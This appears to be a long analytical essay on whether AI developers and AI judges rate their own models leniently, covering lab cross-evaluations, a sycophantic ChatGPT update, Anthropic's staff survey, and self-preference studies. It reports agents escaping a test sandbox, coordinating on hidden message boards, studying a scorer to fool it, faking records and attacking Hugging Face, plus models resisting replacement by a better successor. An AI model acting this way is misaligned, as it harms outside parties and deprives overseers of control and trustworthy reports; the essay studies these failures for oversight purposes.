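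In one of the jailbreak tests, OpenAI discounted a result that made its own models look better. An automated grader had scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the difference came from the grader's mistakes. It often counted a response as harmful when the model had steered the user towards something safe instead of flatly refusing, and this happened more often with Claude.

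Anthropic discounted a result that made its own models look dangerous. In a test of whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the test set-up, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns and so may have made OpenAI's models less capable. They are probably right, but a lenient evaluator would also look for this kind of explanation.

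Both companies also risked less by admitting faults in models they had just replaced. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in August, and its report repeatedly mentions how much GPT-5 improves on the older models' weaknesses. Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had improved on Opus 4. The labs also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, so either might have been harsher, or more self-serving, in private.

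### Why the exercise can't measure leniency

The cross-rating model applies only if both labs grade the same transcripts, but here each lab graded the transcripts from its own tests. Those tests may favor or disadvantage the lab's own models, regardless of how leniently it grades them.

Let H be the number of points that a lab's test adds to its own model's measured harm, compared with a rival's. If a lab designs its tests around its own model's known weaknesses, H will be positive. If its test equipment works best with its own model, H will be negative. Suppose that H and the leniency L are the same for both labs, and call the true difference in harm between the models d. Each lab's rating of A's model minus its rating of B's is then:

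Lab A: d − L + H

Lab B: d + L − H

Subtracting the second from the first gives −2(L − H), so the calculation yields L − H instead of L. Two labs that each take 6 points off their own model's harm rate would look fair if their tests also added 6 points to it. If the tests took off 6 points instead, the labs would look twice as lenient as they are.

H was almost certainly not zero in 2025, and it probably differed between tests:

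- OpenAI's human testers had found the prompts for one instruction-following test by attacking OpenAI's own models. OpenAI then replayed the same prompts to Claude, which may have had different weaknesses that the test never probed.
- OpenAI had developed almost all of its 13 scheming scenarios, which test whether a model lies or cheats under pressure, against its smaller reasoning models. Even so, it found almost no difference between the two companies' models.
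- Anthropic ran most of its simulated conversations through software built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts, which could make them look either clumsy or harmless.
- Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind, and it had to change them before o3 and o4-mini could take part.

When Claude Opus 4 graded the answers, it usually couldn't see which model had written them, so it had little chance to favour Claude by name. Hiding the model's identity is good practice, but it also removes much of the bias that cross-rating is meant to measure. Claude might still have preferred answers written in a style like its own, but that would be self-preference in a model rather than leniency in Anthropic's staff.

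Both companies warn against exact comparisons between their models. The labs could measure L better by cross-rating a few hundred existing transcripts and telling the graders whose model produced each one. This would require no new tests, but the labs would have to agree to publish the grades whatever the results.

### Do practitioners rate their own systems more leniently than others'?

There appears to be no published experiment or survey in which AI practitioners rated the same harms in both their own systems and other people's. Researchers usually ask practitioners only about the systems those practitioners build.

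*The Perils of Agency* (2026) came fairly close to testing whether developers underrate the harms of their own products. It interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents for customers and staff to use. The developers rated how relevant various risks were to their own product, then ranked five of them and explained their ranking. They weren't asked to rate anyone else's product. A developer who gave a risk a low rating may have been lenient, or may have known that her product couldn't cause that kind of harm.

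A small addition would have made this a test of whether developers rate their own products leniently. The developers came from different product teams, so the researchers could have paired them across teams and had each one rate both products. With 35 people, and a gap between each person's two ratings that varies by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, the average gap would have a standard error of about a quarter of a point. The study would almost certainly detect a one-point gap but would miss a half-point gap about half the time. The raters would also be colleagues at one company, who may be kinder to each other's products than to a competitor's.

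Some older interviews suggest that practitioners may see ethics as somebody else's problem. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019). All six said that ethics was useful to their organisation but that their development practices didn't take it into account. One, who led development of a medical system, thought the debate about AI ethics didn't affect most companies, except perhaps Google and a few others like it.

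That remark comes closer than any other in these interviews to comparing the speaker's own work with other people's. It may have been fair in 2019, when a small company's software could do far less damage than Google's. The same person said the team thought about ethical questions even less because strict medical regulations had already settled most of them. If that is common, strict rules could make products safer but make developers less likely to notice a harm the rules don't cover.

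The companies did show some concern about harm in practice. All five, for example, worried about whether their own developers could understand how their systems worked, but only three had clearly done anything about it. Vakkuri and colleagues didn't ask how other companies handled the same problem, so the interviews can't show whether the respondents judged themselves more leniently than they would have judged others.

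In more recent interviews, practitioners blame their organisations more than themselves. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine people who build, manage or govern AI systems. They attributed AI bias partly to historical inequality and partly to employers that put speed ahead of ethical reflection. The criticism of employers may well be accurate, and it matches what Reuel and colleagues heard, but it is also comfortable for employees to believe because it puts the fault with their managers.

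Because of the bias blind spot, interviews are a poor way to detect whether developers judge their own models' harms leniently. Even the unusually candid developers who spoke to Reuel and colleagues described what their companies chose to test and publish, not how leniently they themselves judged harms.

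## How does discretion shape a developer's safety decisions?

Developers sometimes publish accounts of how they reached a decision. These can reveal more than interviews because they record what the company knew at the time. OpenAI has explained why it released a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days, and how its agents came to break into another company's systems. Anthropic has let an outside group examine the evidence behind its claim that a model couldn't yet do its researchers' jobs. In each case the rules left room for judgement, and staff interpreted the evidence in a way that let the work continue. OpenAI has also made at least two decisions that seem to go against its commercial interest, which any account of bias must also explain.

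### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch.

OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and usefulness, along with safety tests that could block a launch but mostly concerned malicious users. Its in-house experts also did "vibe checks", chatting with the model to see how it felt to use. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

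OpenAI's automated tests of GPT-4o generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI therefore had to decide how much weight to give the testers' vague unease against the good results. It launched the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

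Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over testers' vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees. But the mistake is easier to see in hindsight, because companies don't publicly apologize for updates that felt slightly off and turned out fine. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a one in eight chance of being bad. Holding it back would be worthwhile only if a bad launch did more than about seven times as much damage as an unnecessary delay.

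OpenAI should have given the favourable A/B result less weight, though. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI's A/B tests then relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether by being useful or by flattering people. Developers of school programmes have a similar advantage when they test pupils on the words their programme taught.

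OpenAI's decision to launch could reflect leniency towards its own model, but a general habit of trusting numbers over impressions would explain it equally well. A company that had licensed a rival's model and seen the same results might well have launched it too. The evidence therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would have been stricter with another developer's model.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. Under the new process, testers' doubts should also carry more weight. OpenAI hasn't said how many testers have to be worried, or how badly, so it has kept most of its discretion.

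### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's safety policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher at the company would be a candidate for level 4 (ASL-4), which calls for stronger safeguards. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests for this ability had become too easy to rule it out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

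METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, gives the most detailed account of the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the survey's questions and summaries of what happened afterwards. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer respondents could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

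Five of the 16 participants chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

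The answer options are a more serious problem than the misreported respondent. Fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same answers as fifteen who each saw a 1% chance, so no set of answers could have supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR recommends adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting staff write in any percentage.

Following up only with worried respondents can distort a survey even if nobody pressures them to change their answers. Suppose 10 of the 30 people surveyed think a model has reached the threshold, but one in five people in each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Twelve people will give the alarming answer, eight who mean it and four who don't. If the company follows up with only those 12, it will correct the four mistakes and report eight, but miss the two worried people who gave the reassuring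 answer by accident. Following up with everyone would have given the true figure of 10.

METR also objects to the survey's wording. Its title named the safety level at stake, and its first line told staff that their answers would be a main input into the decision on ASL-4. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considers these issues minor, and it has no reason to think that Anthropic put heavy pressure on the five respondents, although it saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with them. It worries more about whether anyone can answer such a question well, because its own trials with software developers have made it doubt people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

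Self-interest could bias these employees' ratings in either direction. Someone who wants the model released on time has a reason to rate it as less capable, while someone who is proud of it, or owns shares in a company that investors value for its rapid progress, has a reason to rate it as more capable. Anthropic could get some evidence of such bias by asking the same people about a rival's model with similar test scores. But they would know the rival's model less well, and METR is especially sceptical of staff's estimates for models they have barely used.

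Anthropic has since published more of its internal evidence. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also calls for more of this evidence but notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

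In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The February figure fits the conclusion Anthropic drew from its survey, while the August figure is hard to explain as an attempt to play down what Claude can do. But Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a model may not fairly judge its own contribution.

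### A right answer from weak evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it didn't think Anthropic's report had established this, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to go on. METR's own tests of the model helped persuade it, as did months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science.

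When Anthropic released the model, it couldn't have known what would happen in those months. METR's agreement therefore shows that the decision turned out well, but not that the evidence at the time justified it. If the argument for release was weak, relying on it again could lead to the wrong decision about a more capable successor.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blogger's commentary on the model's system card, came to much the same view. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model without ASL-4 protections, but that its system for deciding such things had broken down. He added that every other developer's system was worse.

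METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) covered the first. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Again, METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

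In its review of the research-automation section, METR also objected to Anthropic's treating full automation of AI research as the danger point. METR replied that AI systems might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only chose the direction, and that progress could then speed up enough to create the same risks. No survey could have resolved this objection, because even if all sixteen employees were honest and well informed, they would have been answering the wrong question.

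METR also thinks Anthropic should argue for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR expects the assumption is correct but lacks the expertise in biology and other fields to check it.

The review changed what Anthropic told the public. METR published one review of the original report and another that left out two criticisms it expected Anthropic to address. METR (2026) similarly expected Anthropic to update the public sabotage report to match a revised draft from March. But METR began its formal review of the research-automation section a month after the release of Opus 4.6 and sent Anthropic the final text on 27 April. That was too late to affect the Opus 4.6 release, though the review could improve the reasoning behind later ones.

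A developer may rely on its earlier conclusions when it assesses a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that the company found no new worrying alignment properties. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but it also means that if Anthropic was too lenient with Fable 5, it has probably been too lenient with Opus 5.

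### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym to measure the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that describes several occasions when its staff saw signs of trouble and had to decide how seriously to take them.

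- In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents had turned an internal software service into a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the same service. OpenAI paused its cybersecurity evaluations, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed on 7 July.

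The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

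Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

Poor communication, rather than leniency, explains part of this. OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, even though responders had identified one a week earlier.

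The decision on 27 June is harder to explain by poor communication, because the responders had already worked out what the agents were doing. If an unknown outsider's software had behaved the same way inside OpenAI's network, the staff would presumably have shut it down at once. They had a legitimate reason to treat their own agents differently, since a model taking a hacking test is supposed to try to hack things. But knowing about the test seems to have made the behaviour look normal when it wasn't.

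### Two accounts of the same attack

OpenAI also invited METR to investigate, together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI's staff and the outside investigators judged much of the same material, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI did not when they tested each other's models in 2025.

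| | OpenAI's technical report | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agents attacked | To find solutions to their tasks | Mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it |
| What set them off | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents | Impossible tasks, large budgets and contact with other agents |
| Tampering with records | No effect on the logs that graders and monitors see | Small-scale fakery in about 7% of the records examined |
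| How unusual it was | An "outlier scenario" | OpenAI researchers described a general tendency to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May |

The two accounts differ most on motive. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported OpenAI's statement that the models were only trying to solve the evaluation, and described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. METR found that the agents could produce the right answer to any task within hours of starting to communicate, days before the attack. They did not submit these answers because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them. Submitting them would have earned full marks.

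A model that studies its evaluator to disguise its cheating is being deceptive, which is a worse sign for anyone who relies on such tests than a model taking a shortcut by looking up an answer. OpenAI's technical report mentions attempts to trick the evaluator, but it presents the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a search for solutions.

OpenAI disclosed the more worrying motive in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day. The post also calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but it explains that many agents kept attacking long after they had the right answer because they were worried about the scorer. Readers of the technical report alone would get a milder impression.

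OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found records in which an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. Both statements may be true if OpenAI means that no agent managed to alter the logs after they were stored, since METR found no successful case of that either. All the fakes METR saw were small tests and easy to spot. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, and OpenAI likewise found little evidence that they were trying to.

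OpenAI's description of the incident as a rare and unexpected combination of events is less convincing because, judging by its own report, each condition seems to have been common. Conditions this common are likely to occur together sooner or later. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained its models to be persistent, and they had been leaving each other messages since May. In a training run that contributed to the research model, the more serious kind of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

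OpenAI's most reassuring claim is that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the incident. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software from those products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. METR thinks that the filters OpenAI had switched off for the evaluation would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and in July a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

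Outsiders haven't checked that claim. According to Greenblatt, METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the earlier incidents in training, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR can therefore confirm that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat, but not OpenAI's explanation of how they learned to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's fixes would address the causes, work that could take weeks or months.

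METR's summaries may be too favorable to the agents. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI's technical report doesn't include the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Those instructions might have excused the agents' behaviour, but METR found that the researchers had clearly told the agents to use only one specific weakness in the software they were testing.

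Overall, OpenAI wasn't especially lenient about how serious the attack was, calling it a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. It was more lenient about how likely such an attack is to happen again, particularly with its products. This part of its account matters most to its customers, and METR had no chance to examine it.

### Which result would have changed the decision?

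Critics often object that developers conclude in evaluation reports that a model is safe enough without saying what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. OpenAI didn't say how much unease among its testers would have stopped the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's survey included an answer that would have indicated danger, but when five people didn't choose the reassuring option, Anthropic asked them what they had meant. It may have been right to ask, but unless a company decides beforehand what it will do with an alarming answer, readers can't tell whether it would have accepted one.

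If a developer would have released a model whatever its tests found, the release is not evidence that the model is safe, though people often treat it that way. Readers then have to judge the test results for themselves.

Developers have given partial replies. Anthropic acknowledged that it expected assessments like its survey to become much more ambiguous, and it accepts that it would need to write a more comprehensive risk report if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability in question. This commits Anthropic to explaining itself more fully, but it doesn't identify a result that would stop a release. OpenAI replied that tests can't catch everything and that some problems are hard to measure, so it promised to block launches based on indirect measures and testers' impressions.

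A limit can be useful even if it is arbitrary. OpenAI has a point that nobody could have set a sensible limit for sycophancy before thinking to measure it, and a fixed number of worried testers would be arbitrary. Still, Anthropic could have written down in advance that if more than two of the 16 employees gave a worrying answer, it would treat the threshold as reached until an outsider had looked at the evidence. This rule might have put a harmless model under stronger safeguards for a few weeks.

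A developer can also change the rule. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic may sincerely believe that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful company. But a company with motivated reasoning would reach the same conclusion, because it could then keep building its product with a clear conscience. The new wording is consistent with both explanations. The revised policy relies on risk reports of the kind METR reviewed, so outsiders can check Anthropic's argument, though they have lost a promise they could hold the company to.

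Looking at many revisions across several companies would be more informative. If developers revise their rules only because they have learned something, the timing shouldn't depend much on how close their latest model is to a threshold. If they mostly loosen a rule shortly before it would disadvantage them, and tighten rules mostly after a public failure, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic update, self-interest is probably involved.

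### When a developer reports bad news about its own model

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety policy. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both decisions are evidence that developers don't always find a reason to carry on.

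OpenAI handled uncertainty about Astra in almost the opposite way from Anthropic with Opus 4.6. In early August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Anthropic's survey didn't rule out a substantial chance that Opus 4.6 was close to its threshold either, but Anthropic treated the model as below it. The companies had different evidence and thresholds, so this doesn't show that OpenAI judges its models more strictly in general.

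The Critical label may not have hurt OpenAI much. OpenAI began rolling Astra out two days after the announcement, though it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. The label also makes the model look powerful, so a company may be tempted to exaggerate a dangerous ability as well as to play down harmful behaviour. In the cross-rating model, L could be positive when a lab rates how often its own model misbehaves and negative when it rates how capable the model is.

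This explanation doesn't fit GPT-6.1 Astra. Few customers want an agent that ignores the limits they set, and cancelling a launch loses revenue. If the report is accurate, OpenAI ran its own tests, got an unflattering result and accepted it at some cost.

Outside pressure may still have strongly influenced the decision to hold the model back. The decision came about two months after the Hugging Face incident, when another escape by an OpenAI model would have harmed the company far more than a delay. OpenAI had said in August that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, because of Astra's abilities. Both an unbiased company and a biased one afraid of a second scandal would probably have held the model back.

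OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in 2025 despite its testers' doubts, and held a model back in 2026. The evidence against release was stronger in 2026 because the tests had gone badly, while in 2025 the results were good and only a few people's impressions counted against the update. The two decisions therefore don't show whether OpenAI had become more careful because the consequences of a mistake had become more serious, though it may have.

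The most informative decisions would be those in which a developer held back a profitable model when public attention was low, for an unflattering reason that outsiders could not have discovered. Such decisions may be more common than they appear, because a company that drops a model before announcing it has no reason to explain why.

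## Do AI models used as judges favour themselves?

AI developers now use language models to score test transcripts for harm, and the grader often belongs to the same family as the model being tested. For its September 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated investigations of each model it compared, and most investigations contained many conversations. Its staff read hundreds of transcripts, a small share of the total.

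A developer that uses its own model as a judge lets its product make part of a judgement that people would otherwise make. Anthropic also did this when its models rated how much of its research Claude leads. thezvi reports Peter Wildeford's complaint that Claude models did so much of the evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. Because time was short, Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was used to evaluate it.

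A grader from the same family as the model it judges could also miss a kind of harm without favouring that model, if training had given both models the same blind spot and the grader missed that harm in a rival model's transcripts too.

Preferring its own answers doesn't always make a model biased. A model that writes the better answer 70% of the time should win 70% of its comparisons, even when it is the judge. If it picks its own answer 80% of the time, only the extra 10 points need another explanation, such as bias.

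### Recognition or familiarity?

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and found a link between recognising it and preferring it. Wataoka and colleagues attributed the preference to familiarity instead that same year, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model on average. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the text's N words just before reading it, then:

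perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. A text has a perplexity of 5 if the model gave every word a one in five chance. Language models write by picking words they consider probable, so their own text usually has a low perplexity for them. A judge that rewards low perplexity will therefore favour its own answers even when it has no information about who wrote them. It will also favour answers by other authors who write the same way.

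The link between recognition and preference is only a correlation. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that a model may write in a style it also treats as good, much as an admirer of Hemingway might imitate him. The model would then favour its own text because of the style rather than because the text is its own.

*Beyond the Surface* found that a judge's response style and its post-training data both affect how strongly it favours itself. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model answers. This could help explain why judges also favour models from their own family, since models trained on similar examples will tend to favour similar answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that a judge's bias towards itself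 and its family distorts model development, especially when models help to improve their successors. Family bias probably matters more for safety testing than strict self-preference, because a lab can easily avoid having a model grade itself but may still use an older model from the same family.

### Questions with a checkable answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses problems with known answers to separate legitimate self-preference from bias. Every judge assessed the same set of models, which ranged widely in ability. Stronger models favoured themselves more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were right more often.

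Judges showed the bias when they had got the problem wrong themselves. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they made one, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own wrong answer. Letting the judge write a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced the bias.

Suppose a strong model gets 10% of questions wrong and, as a judge, prefers its own wrong answer in 80% of those cases. A weak model gets 40% wrong and prefers its own answer in 50% of those cases. The strong model then wrongly favours itself on 8% of all questions, and the weak model on 20%. A developer that replaced the weak judge with the strong one would get fewer wrong verdicts, but the new judge would be worse at catching its own mistakes.

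Some of those verdicts may not be favouritism, since a judge that can't solve a problem may accept the same wrong answer from anyone.

Harm is harder to check than mathematics. A researcher can establish whether an agent deleted a file or sent a confidential document, and could test graders on such facts. But there is no definitive answer to whether a reply to a distressed user was reckless or merely clumsy, and graders can most easily be lenient in such cases.

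### Changing a model's name

Lehr and her colleagues changed who the judge was supposed to be, which would be impossible in an experiment with people. Their basic test was a word-association task. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war". The model had to put one of the names after each word.

On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 paired words in ways that favoured their own names between 87% and 98% of the time, where 50% would show no preference. But when Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for programmers, its figures fell to 51% and 53%.

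The likely reason is that the website's hidden instructions identify the model as ChatGPT, while the programmers' version has no such instruction. Lehr and colleagues therefore added a line that gave the model an identity. GPT-4o favoured GPT more than 90% of the time when the line gave its true name, and less than 1% of the time when it named a rival. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferences mostly reversed too, although its preference for Gemini over GPT only disappeared. The effect appeared even with Kingo, a model made up for the study.

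The choice in this task is all or nothing, so a slight tilt towards one name could produce a score near 100%. Lehr and colleagues also asked for ratings in three more realistic cases:

- a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another
- a proposal for security software built on one of the models
- a medical chatbot, which the model had to rate for safety

In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its comparisons and Gemini in 8 of 12. The differences were much smaller than in the word task, mostly a few tenths of a point.

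These ratings suit the cross-rating model unusually well, because a single model can play both judges. GPT-4o gave the medical chatbots these average safety ratings:

| | GPT-powered chatbot | Gemini-powered chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Told it is ChatGPT | 4.766 | 4.614 |
| Told it is Gemini | 4.568 | 5.115 |

A higher number means safer here, so leniency adds to the rating:

(4.766 − 4.614) − (4.568 − 5.115) = 0.699 = 2L

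L is therefore about 0.35 points. The remaining difference is −0.20, so GPT-4o rated the Gemini-powered chatbot slightly safer once the effect of the assigned identity cancels out. This assumes that GPT-4o was equally lenient under both names.

The same calculation shows bias even in the one comparison that significantly favoured a rival. Under its own name, Gemini rated a Claude-powered chatbot 0.14 points safer than a Gemini-powered one. When the instructions told Gemini that it was Claude, the gap grew to 0.38. Gemini was therefore lenient towards its own chatbot by 0.12 points, even though it rated the Claude-powered one safer both times.

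Lehr and colleagues conclude that a model's information about its own identity causes the preference. Their experiments support this better than the earlier correlations did, because familiarity can't explain a preference that shifts to match a false name. But telling a model that it is ChatGPT may also work as an instruction to play a part, and a model playing a company's assistant would probably speak well of the company. The very small p-values also come largely from repeating a few scenarios many times, so they don't show that the result holds for others.

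*The Quiet Bundling*, a blog post about bias in coding agents, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 inside their makers' coding tools, with about 3,600 decisions across three studies. In the code review study, the agents didn't rate their own company's code more favourably. The models were newer than Lehr's, and code may leave less room for opinion than a job candidate does.

### Should the new model replace the old one?

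A stronger test of self-interest is to ask a model whether something better should replace it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about software upgrades. Each decision listed the scores of a current system and a proposed successor on three to five standard tests. The successor scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average.

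Each model made every decision twice, once as the current system and once as the successor. Recommending the upgrade both times is consistent, and so is rejecting it both times, since a small improvement may not be worth the trouble of switching. The self-preservation rate is the share of decisions in which a model rejected the upgrade as the current system but recommended it as the successor.

The rate exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that answered by coin toss would score 25%, so the lower rates could partly be noise. But such a model would also vote against its own role 25% of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues found that pattern extremely rare.

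Biased models often brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned when they were in the role of the current system. In the role of the successor, they dismissed the same costs and called a small gain a critical advantage. They did this most when the scores were close, and less as the successor's lead grew. An engineer does much the same when she looks for flaws only in test results she doesn't like.

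Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to decide as outsiders. Here the models tended to keep the old system when the gain was small and replace it when the gain was larger. When the most biased models played the successor, their votes were much closer to their outsider votes than when they played the current system, so most of the distortion came from resisting replacement.

In another version, the current system was a known security risk that produced malicious code or unsafe dependencies more often than its successor. Six models still scored between 31% and 78%, three of them higher than on the ordinary version and three lower.

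More computation helped. The table shows self-preservation rates for models with less and more reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | 33.2% |

The two versions of Qwen3-30B also had different training, so computation may not account for the whole gap between them. A model that reasons for longer may also infer that it is being tested. When Migliarini and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated, its rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the other version's rose slightly. But the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, so the fall could be due to chance.

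Claude's low rate may not mean that it weighed the evidence fairly, since a judge that always gives way would also be consistent. In a further test with real models and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any challenger as its replacement, including some with worse results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger profile.

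Recommending an upgrade also differs from grading harm, and the scenarios assigned each model a side, so a model's answer may reflect that role rather than self-deception. When Migliarini and colleagues told the non-reasoning Qwen3-30B to put the company's interests first, its rate fell by 28 points, to 48%, so some of the original rate probably came from role-playing.

### Rating an action it has just taken

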